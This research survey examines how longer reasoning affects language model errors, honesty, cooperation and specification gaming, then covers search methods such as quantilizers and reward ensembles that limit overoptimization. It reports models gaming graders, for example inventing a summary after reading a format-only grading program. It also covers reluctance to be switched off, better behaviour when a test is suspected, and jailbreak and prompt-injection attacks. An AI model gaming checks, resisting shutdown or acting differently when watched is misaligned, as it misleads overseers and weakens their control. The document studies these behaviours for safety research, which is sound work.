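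## What longer reasoning does to errors and misconduct

A language model that reasons before it answers usually has no clear result, like the outcome of a finished game, to correct its judgments. The same model proposes each step, judges it and decides when to stop, so a single false belief can affect all three.

Extended reasoning is still a form of search, because the model can try an answer, look for problems and replace it. It can move much further from the policy's first suggestions than best-of-n can, because every sentence of reasoning changes the probabilities of what comes next. An answer the model would almost never give immediately can become its usual answer after a page of reasoning.

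Longer reasoning can override a model's bad tendencies. For example, a model that tends to agree with users may find a user's mistake while working through the claim. Longer reasoning can also lead a model to an exploit it would not have produced immediately, such as code that passes a faulty test without solving the problem. In other cases, a model can reach the right answer early and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning.

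### Effort and training

Many models now have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026) describes five or six effort levels for each model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026. Researchers can therefore vary the effort without changing the model's weights.

Developers usually teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, often by rewarding correct answers to math and coding problems. This training changes the policy as well as the length of its reasoning. So if a reasoning model cheats more often than an older model that answers directly, either the extra reasoning or the training could be responsible.

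Changing the effort setting is a cleaner but imperfect test. Models learn during training what each setting means, so a higher setting may change more than the length of their reasoning. It also doesn't guarantee that they will reason. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that raising one model's effort setting increased the share of questions on which it visibly reasoned from zero to only 21.8%. Its choices didn't measurably change, but this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, since the model still didn't visibly reason on most questions.

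### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one set of experiments, they asked for more or less reasoning, using effort settings or a budget in the prompt. In the other, they didn't mention a budget, but collected five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

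The simplest task was counting. In a typical question, you have an apple and an orange, and the model must work out how many fruits you have despite some irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90%, or to about 80% when the irrelevant material was computer code.

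Other models behaved differently. When the prompt included five irrelevant statements and the researchers set no reasoning budget, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on this version, and it improved on the version with code when the researchers asked it to reason more.

In their written reasoning, models often started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. They seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt. That is sensible for most questions, but here it led them to reject a correct answer.

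Familiar wording caused a related error. In one example, models were told about a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often tried to apply the solution to the famous birthday problem, and did worse with larger reasoning budgets. Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because they made the famous problem harder to recognize.

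In a second task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, such as how long they slept and studied. Study time correlated most strongly with the actual grade, at 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time. As it reasoned more, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades poorly, and its predictions became less accurate. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved.

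Worked examples largely corrected this problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their real grades, all the models made smaller errors, and for most of them longer reasoning stopped doing harm. The examples gave the models outside evidence to check their assumptions against, and the models often based a prediction on the most similar student.

The third task used 200 logic puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out, for instance, who lives in which house. When models chose how long to reason, their longer responses were less accurate. In the shortest responses, the models usually worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tested many possibilities and repeatedly questioned correct deductions.

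However, errors may cause long responses rather than result from them, since a model that makes an early mistake may keep reasoning because the clues no longer fit. Varying the requested reasoning budget is a better test of cause and effect, and the puzzle results from that test were mostly noisy or uneven. The evidence that longer reasoning itself causes errors is therefore stronger for Claude Opus 4's counting than for the puzzles.

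Gema and colleagues built or chose these tasks to expose the problem. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant information, accuracy stayed high as the models reasoned for longer. So longer reasoning usually helps, but it can do harm when the quick answer is already right and the prompt contains something misleading.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Longer reasoning can also change how consistent a model's errors are. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

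error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

The table shows this calculation for a question with four options. It uses squared error, one of three versions the researchers tried, all with similar results.

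| The model's answers | Share of error from bias | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong 60% of the time, always the same option | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong 60% of the time, spread evenly over three options | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, always the same option | 10% | 90% |

The last row shows that rare errors count as inconsistent even if they are all alike. High incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model's mistakes are random in every sense.

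Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. On questions where models reasoned for longer, a larger share of the error came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared responses to the same question. On the science questions, responses longer than the median were much less consistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate. Programming attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

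Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct mistakes, whereas an unusually long response at a fixed budget may mean that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

Averaging over samples also helped. The researchers averaged the probabilities that o4-mini gave to each option over up to 32 responses. The variance fell in proportion to the number of responses, while the bias stayed the same, much as majority voting removes scattered errors but not shared ones. A system can't average over attempts in this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

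These results and Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons and used different measures. Althoubi compared models with reasoning on and off, and looked only at whether two wrong answers matched. Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning, and their measure also rises when a model alternates between right and wrong answers.

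Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear targets, which they don't think were badly specified. A model trained on a flawed score may consistently pursue that score, and the researchers worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate as models become more capable. Search programs show this kind of bias when they repeatedly exploit the same loopholes in their evaluators.

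### Honesty and stable answers

A model that can identify the right conduct may still recommend something else. Yuan and colleagues tested this with dilemmas in which honesty costs money. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either telling the truth or staying silent.

When models had to answer immediately, they favored honesty about 80% of the time, though less often when being honest meant giving up more. Reasoning first made honesty more likely in every model family tested, and honesty generally increased as the researchers lengthened the reasoning from one sentence to 64. For Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model trained to reason, thinking improved honesty, but how long it thought made almost no difference. People, by contrast, tend to be more honest under time pressure.

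Yuan and colleagues found reasons to doubt the obvious explanation, that reasoning turns up good arguments for honesty. They gave another model the reasoning without the final recommendation and asked it to predict the recommendation. Its predictions were right about 97% of the time when the reasoning led to honesty, but only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance, when the reasoning led to deception. Much of the reasoning was a balanced list of pros and cons.

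The researchers argue that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. They reworded the dilemmas, sampled new responses and added random noise to the models' internal activity. Each change turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. When they checked which option a model favored after each sentence of its reasoning, it stayed with honesty for longer stretches than with deception. On this view, reasoning shifts the model between answers, and it tends to settle on the more stable one.

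#### A model whose stable answer is bad

The same process would make a model less honest if deception were the more stable answer. Suppose a model favors honesty 60% of the time before it starts to reason. After each sentence, it has a 30% chance of switching from the less stable answer to the more stable one, and a 5% chance of switching the other way.

| Sentences of reasoning | Honest answers, if honesty is more stable | Honest answers, if deception is more stable |
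|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 44% |
| 4 | 81% | 22% |
| 16 | 86% | 14% |

In this invented example, the starting point and further reasoning soon stop affecting the rate. The final rate depends only on the two switching probabilities. A developer who found that reasoning made one model more honest couldn't assume it would do the same for a model with different training.

Yuan and colleagues studied only models already trained to be helpful assistants. They ask whether that training makes deception unstable. If it does, other training could make a bad answer stable instead. They also measured what models recommend, which may differ from what the models would do themselves.

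*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared the reasoning and answers of Qwen models on questions about self-interest. After training on entirely harmful data, the models' reasoning was good more often than their answers. When the two disagreed, the reasoning was usually good and the answer bad. The check was coarse, but it suggests that a model can reason to an acceptable conclusion and still give a bad answer.

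### Reasoning that overrides a good impulse

Longer reasoning has the opposite effect on cooperation to the one it has on honesty. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests models with a public goods game. Each of four players can keep their points or contribute them to a shared project, which doubles the contributions and divides the total equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, but the group gains 100. If all four contribute, they all double their points.

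GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that answers directly, contributed in 96% of trials. When it was told to break the decision into five or six steps and work through them, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect. Since the weights stayed the same, the additional training that produces reasoning models can't have caused the drop.

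The steps help to explain the change. GPT-4o wrote them from the original instructions, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The model had in effect set its own objective for the search, and contributing is a mistake under that objective. Whether the change is a flaw depends on what the designers want, because free-riding earns a single player more in one round.

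Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of the public goods game and of the prisoner's dilemma, a similar game for two players.

| Ordinary and reasoning versions | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 95% and 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% and 2% | 96% and 3% |
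| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 3% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99% and 93% | 100% and 96% |

Only the Claude row compares a single model with reasoning on and off. It shows the smallest drops in cooperation, apart from DeepSeek's in the prisoner's dilemma, where V3 hardly cooperated to begin with. The large differences in the OpenAI and Google rows may therefore come partly from training. But GPT-4o cooperated less when given added reasoning steps, so reasoning can reduce cooperation without new training.

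The lower cooperation reduced players' earnings when the game continued. In groups of four that played ten rounds, players in all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 in all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more, but GPT-4o contributed less in later rounds.

### Specification gaming

Honesty and cooperation tests show how reasoning affects an impulse the model already has. To game a specification, a model may also have to find an opportunity to do so. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users or developers didn't intend.

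In one setting, the model must record sales but can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a customer service model can avoid bad ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. Two settings involve programming problems where one test expects a wrong result, so a program can pass every test only if it is written to satisfy the faulty one.

In a data-entry task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty. The model read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary in that format. Without reading the program, the model would have had less evidence that this exploit would earn a good score.

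#### More effort in the same model

The researchers ran six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at low and high effort, which meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six gamed their instructions more often at high effort, although the margins of error overlapped for three of them. OpenAI's models showed the largest increases.

If effort made no difference, all six models would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. That figure is calculated as if the models were independent, but they all faced the same eight settings. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. In the sales task, for example, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more.

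The two Claude models gamed their instructions at least as often with no reasoning as at any other reasoning level. A little reasoning may override a bad impulse, while a lot may uncover more exploits. The differences were small, so this explanation is tentative. Still, comparing only low and high effort can miss an improvement between no reasoning and some.

Other studies found that more reasoning effort helped or made no difference. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a general instruction to pursue profit raised o4-mini's rate of permissive answers by about 20 percentage points at low and default effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. This test was preliminary, with ten trials per condition, and models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models went along with attempts to manipulate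 them almost equally often at medium and high effort.

#### The training behind the reasoning

Training had a larger and clearer effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four gamed their instructions more often afterward, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged across the models, gaming roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. The larger rise in coding would make sense if models learned to exploit faulty tests while training on programming problems.

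In three of the pairs, the earlier model didn't reason at length, so training and extra reasoning changed together. In the fourth pair, from the OLMo family, both models write out their reasoning, so it comes closest to testing training alone. It showed the smallest increase, 32%. That figure may understate the effect of training, because the earlier OLMo model had learned to imitate reasoning written by other trained models and may have picked up some of their habits.

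Greater ability also explains part of the rise. Some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat. For example, a model that fails to complete any of its data entry can't invent the missing item.

Other work supports a role for training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether models act because they expect a reward. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization involved in the study, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase this tendency as training proceeds. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a way to measure which training pressures make such a trait more common.

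Reasoning about rewards can also go wrong. OpenAI describes a model that had been through a lot of reinforcement learning and wrote elaborate speculation about how its answers would be graded. A model may correctly recognize that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience to dangerous instructions. Longer reasoning then optimizes for the model's mistaken guess about the grading.

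### Questions about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave their models 15 sets of safety questions at different reasoning lengths. One set is about how the model would feel about being switched off, for example because its developers have built a better assistant. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned more. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

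Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 usually denied wanting to continue. With a large reasoning budget, it often said it was reluctant to stop, in increasingly emotional language, while asking whether the feeling was real or simulated. The longer answers could reflect a preference that the short ones left out. They could also result from drift, with each paragraph of introspection making another like it more likely.

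The result needs some caution because the researchers singled out this set for its clear pattern, and most of the others showed flat or noisy trends. With 15 sets of questions and several models, a few trends will appear by chance. Hägele and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. The fall from 60% to 47% is therefore a change in the average of very inconsistent answers, and what a model writes about being switched off may not predict what it would do.

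### Resisting attacks

Reasoning can protect a model from attacks when the model has a clear rule to check its answer against. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt. The attacker filled that section with text meant to make the model answer 42 or add one to the correct answer.

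Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned more. The same happened when the researchers hid instructions in a web page the models were reading. They hadn't trained the models against these attacks, so the protection came from the extra reasoning.

In some cases, an attack became more successful at first as the model reasoned more. One attacker tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, which requires solving the problem and then multiplying. The model couldn't do this with very little reasoning. It could with a moderate amount, but with even more reasoning it ignored the attack. Researchers who tested only up to a moderate amount would have concluded that reasoning made the model less safe.

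More reasoning didn't reliably stop the model from answering requests for harmful information. Another AI model rewrote forbidden questions until they looked harmless, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. For example, it turned a question about hiding suicide plans into a request to compare privacy tools. People often disagreed about whether such an answer broke the rules. The model had no clear standard to apply, so further checking couldn't determine whether the answer was allowed.

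The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without telling them the model's reasoning effort level. They collected 20 successful attacks at each of five levels and then tried each attack at the other levels. A success took an average of 11 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and nearly 23 at the highest, so more reasoning effort made attacks harder but didn't stop them. Attacks found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 30% at the next and about 20% at the top three.

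An attacker can also try to make a model reason less. The researchers found a prompt that did this, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Unusually short reasoning is easy to detect, so developers can watch for this attack.

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) tested Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.6 with and without disruptive changes to the input. Deeper reasoning improved accuracy on the original questions but also increased the damage the changes did. Altered input, like the irrelevant statements in the counting task, gives a model more misleading material to work with.

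### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are at least one generation old. The newest ones cheat less often in several tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives early results from a test set that tempts models to take forbidden shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

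Robustness to attacks has also improved. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, much harder to manipulate into breaking its rules than GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes this to new safety training. These are differences between models, so they don't show whether more reasoning effort makes any of the newer models safer or less safe.

Low rates of misconduct are also becoming harder to interpret. In one of peralice's tests, adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line only cut cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. Apollo Research had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, according to the AI news site Transformer.

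This could also distort comparisons between effort levels. If a model is more likely to notice a test when it reasons for longer, it may behave better at high effort in experiments than in ordinary use. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for signs of this in their experiments and found that models very rarely mentioned being tested. But they could see only part of most models' reasoning, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

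## Methods that limit how far search exploits its score

Lowering a model's reasoning effort limits its search, as does drawing fewer drafts in best-of-n. Other methods keep the extra drafts but change how the search uses their scores, so that a few badly overrated answers can't dominate the output.

### Searching less

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure for finding how large n can get in best-of-n before true quality falls. It needs a set of replies with both the ordinary score and a more trustworthy rating, perhaps from a larger reward model that would take too much compute to run on every draft. Best-of-n makes a reply about n·F^(n−1) times as likely, where F is the fraction of replies that score no higher, so this one set is enough to estimate average true quality at any n. HedgeTune then solves for the n at which further drafts stop helping.

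The procedure assumes that there is only one such point. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. As a counterexample, suppose a reply is good only if its score ranks between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then outputs a good reply 49% of the time with one draft, 90% with 10, about 10% with 1,000 and almost always with 100,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is plausible for many reward models but needs checking.

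Best-of-n is also hard to assess from a small sample when n is large. Best-of-1,000 nearly always picks a reply from the top 1%, so the estimate depends on the few sampled replies that rank that high.

#### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n drafts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0, every draft is equally likely. At very large λ, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the top-scoring draft. At λ = 1, a draft that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

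The table applies both methods to the invented chatbot whose reward model gives wrong replies 1 point, plain correct replies 5 and flattering correct replies 6. Their true qualities are 0, 10 and 7. The soft version draws so many drafts that the batch has the same mix of replies as the policy.

| Method | Wrong | Plain | Flattering | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4.7 |
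| Best of 5 | 3% | 56% | 41% | 8.5 |
| Best of 16 | under 0.01% | 19% | 81% | 7.6 |
| Soft, λ = 1 | 1% | 59% | 40% | 8.7 |
| Soft, λ = 4 | under 0.01% | 7% | 93% | 7.2 |

Best-of-n works best here with five drafts, and λ = 1 is close to the best setting for soft selection. Soft selection does slightly better because it responds to how much scores differ. The four-point gap between wrong and plain replies cuts the odds of a wrong reply by a factor of 55, while the one-point gap in favor of flattery multiplies its odds by only 2.7. Flattery is still four times as common as in single drafts.

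Khalaf and colleagues tested tuned soft selection on 60,000 replies to one prompt from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They set the score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring 5% of replies, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more drafts, soft selection gave roughly 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n.

They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, reversing a quarter of the labels in some runs. When best-of-n overoptimized, soft selection with a tuned λ reached the peak quality and avoided the decline. When the score conflicted with true quality from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no search.

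With many drafts, soft selection approaches the distribution with the highest average score for its KL divergence from the policy. Khalaf and colleagues show that a simpler method, Best-of-Poisson, comes within 0.007 nats of that distribution when scores are evenly spread. It runs best-of-n with a new random number of drafts each time. This raises the score more efficiently, but true quality still rose and then fell in their tests. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning helped no more than stopping early.

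### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed a method called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the policy's proposals by score and picks one at random from the best fraction, q. However many options the search examines, no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the policy alone.

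Suppose the policy would cause a disaster once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with q = 1% would cause it at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if the score ranks the disaster first. Best-of-100 has the same limit, but best-of-10,000 could cause the disaster as often as once in 100 decisions. A quantilizer that draws 10,000 drafts and picks at random from the top 100 keeps the limit at about once in 10,000.

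The same limit applies to expected harm, and the designer doesn't have to specify what counts as harm. At q = 10%, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the policy's. Taylor proved that no other strategy with this limit achieves a higher expected score. For example, choices from the top 1% rank at the 99.5th percentile on average, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100, which has the same 100-fold limit.

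A quantilizer restricts rare good answers as much as the rare bad ones it protects against. If one draft in 10,000 solves a problem, a quantilizer at q = 1% outputs a solution at most 1% of the time, even if the score is perfectly accurate.

The quantilizer's guarantee also assumes that the policy is safe. If the policy causes the disaster once in 1,000 decisions, quantilizing at q = 1% limits the risk only to one in 10 per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, even a one-in-10,000 risk has a 63% chance of happening at least once, compared with 1% for the original one-in-a-million risk. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

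#### When the guarantee holds

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the direction of the score's errors matters. Suppose a policy imitates people, and the score leaves out harms that average 0.1 points per human action. A quantilizer at q = 1% then loses at most 10 points to those harms on average. This limit disappears if the score also leaves out benefits of any size, because rare, enormous benefits could have offset equally enormous harms in the human average, and the quantilizer might keep only the harms.

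*When to use quantilization* adds two practical conditions. Performance slightly better than a human demonstrator's must be good enough for the task, and small departures from imitation must bring a worthwhile gain.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. A reinforcement learning agent trained on that score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers instead learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

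In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than the agents that maximized the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained quantilizers only approximated ideal ones, which may explain the mismatch between the guarantee and the result.

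#### How small the fraction can be

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule for how selective a search should be when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the goal, selecting less than a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is nearly half of the candidates. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

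The problem is much weaker when errors are normally distributed. So the rule is probably too strict for reward models like the two Kwa and colleagues tested, which didn't seem to have heavy-tailed scores.

### Ensembles of reward models

A quantilizer treats all high-scoring answers alike, but some of their scores may be more reliable than others. One way to find the unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree.

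*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting half the variance from the average to penalize disagreement. Suppose four models give a reply 2 points and one gives it 9. The average is 3.4, so averaging would rank the reply above one that all five models score at 3. The other two methods would rank it below that reply, because its lowest score is 2 and its penalized average is about −0.5.

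The researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed, and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

Best-of-n showed no overoptimization at up to 12,500 drafts when it ranked them by the lowest score from several reward models or by a score that penalized disagreement among the models. Averaging the scores without that penalty did not prevent overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All three methods ended with higher gold rewards than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminating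 it also required a small KL penalty.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models works if at least one of them doesn't overrate the reply. If each of five models independently has a 10% chance of overrating a bad reply, all five do so only once in 100,000 cases. But reward models that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons are unlikely to err independently. If the comparisons favor long replies, all five will probably learn to favor them. If the models always err together, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many are added. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

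### Pessimism about rare answers

With only one reward model, a designer can still assume that its scores are less trustworthy for answers the policy rarely gives. Huang and colleagues built a search on this principle, which researchers call pessimism. It works in three steps:

1. The system draws a batch of drafts and uses their scores to calculate a cutoff.
2. It draws new drafts one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.
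3. It outputs the first draft that it accepts.

The parameter β sets the strength of the pessimism. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, and the highest-scoring reply becomes 10 times as likely as under the policy alone. Drawing more drafts makes the cutoff more accurate without raising that factor. A larger β lowers both the cutoff and the factor.

The weights rise linearly above the cutoff, while those in soft best-of-n rise exponentially. Linear weights limit how much probability can move to rare replies that the reward model badly misjudges. Exponential weights can fail to guarantee this, however the designer sets them.

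Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school-level arithmetic problems. Best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as it drew more drafts, while the pessimistic search's accuracy didn't decline. However, Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the pessimistic search in these experiments, either by being more accurate or by needing fewer drafts. Block worked on both papers.

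#### Measuring how unusual an answer is

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that the earlier method is too conservative because it penalizes all rare replies, including those that are better than usual. Their alternative, "caution", lowers each reply's score according to how unusual it looks to the reward model.

One method trains a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a reply, using only typical replies from the policy. The network predicts well for replies like those and poorly for unfamiliar ones. The search subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each reply's score, then picks the reply with the highest result. The method requires no human labels, and calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the reward.

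The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy, with up to 512 drafts per question. They trained the second network only on GSM8K but also tested it on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of drafts, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Questions | Plain best-of-n | Caution | Penalty without the reward model's score |
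|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by about three percentage points and removed most of the decline. Accuracy with caution still ended 1.5 points below its peak, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising throughout.

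On the two harder sets, the search did best when it ignored the reward model's score and chose the most typical-looking reply. Using the score therefore made its choices worse, and caution only partly offset this. A designer would need some questions with known answers to discover that the score had become harmful.

Two examples suggest that part of the improvement may come from favoring the expected format, which is easier than recognizing faulty reasoning. For one question, the reward model's top-ranked reply out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that ignored the requested format. Caution moved it to 996th. For another question, caution moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

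A larger second network predicted the reward model's representations more accurately but gave worse results, because it also predicted them well for unfamiliar replies. Training the second network to predict the output of a random network, a common way to detect novelty in reinforcement learning, worked much worse than training it to predict those representations.

### Whether best-of-n is a poor method

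Huang and colleagues judge a search by the average true reward of its outputs. They compare it with a better policy and calculate how far it falls short. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + √(n·ε²),

where C measures how rarely the policy proposes the better policy's answers, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the policy's drafts. More drafts shrink the first term by making good answers easier to find, but enlarge the second by making overrated answers easier to find.

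If C is 10 and ε² is 0.0001, the two terms in the best-of-n formula both equal 0.1 at 100 drafts. The pessimistic search has a shortfall of about √(C·ε²), or 0.03, and no method can guarantee a substantially smaller one. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n falls short by about as much as its formula allows, so by this measure it is suboptimal even with the best choice of n.

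Sriraman and Block judge a search by its win rate against the policy's ordinary replies, and they measure the reward model's error differently, by how often it ranks two drafts in the wrong order. Under these definitions, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The pessimistic search can do far worse than the best achievable win rate.

#### Why the measure changes the answer

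Unlike average reward, win rate doesn't depend on how much better one reply is than another. Suppose nearly all replies are worth about 1 point, but one in 1,000 is worth 100. A search that outputs replies at the 90th percentile wins 90% of its comparisons with ordinary replies. A search that always found the rare reply would win almost 100%, only about 10 percentage points more, but its average reward would be about 99 points higher.

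According to Sriraman and Block, Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-n is suboptimal depends on small sets of improbable replies that greatly affect average reward. Such replies hardly affect the win rate, so the same construction can't show that best-of-n does badly by that measure.

Win rate suits the comparisons that people supply, but it treats every loss alike. A medical chatbot loses one comparison whether it recommends a dangerous dose or writes a slightly clumsy sentence. Average reward is more informative for a system whose rare mistakes can be severe, provided that someone can quantify the harm reasonably well.

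The two analyses agree on questions where every answer is either right or wrong. The average reward is then the share of right answers, and the win rate rises and falls with it. Both analyses find best-of-n optimal here if the designer chooses n well.

#### A variant that tolerates more drafts

According to both papers, best-of-n overoptimizes when n is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw n drafts and output one at random from the top n/M, where the designer chooses M. With M = 16 and 1,600 drafts, the system picks from the top 100. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they derive it differently.

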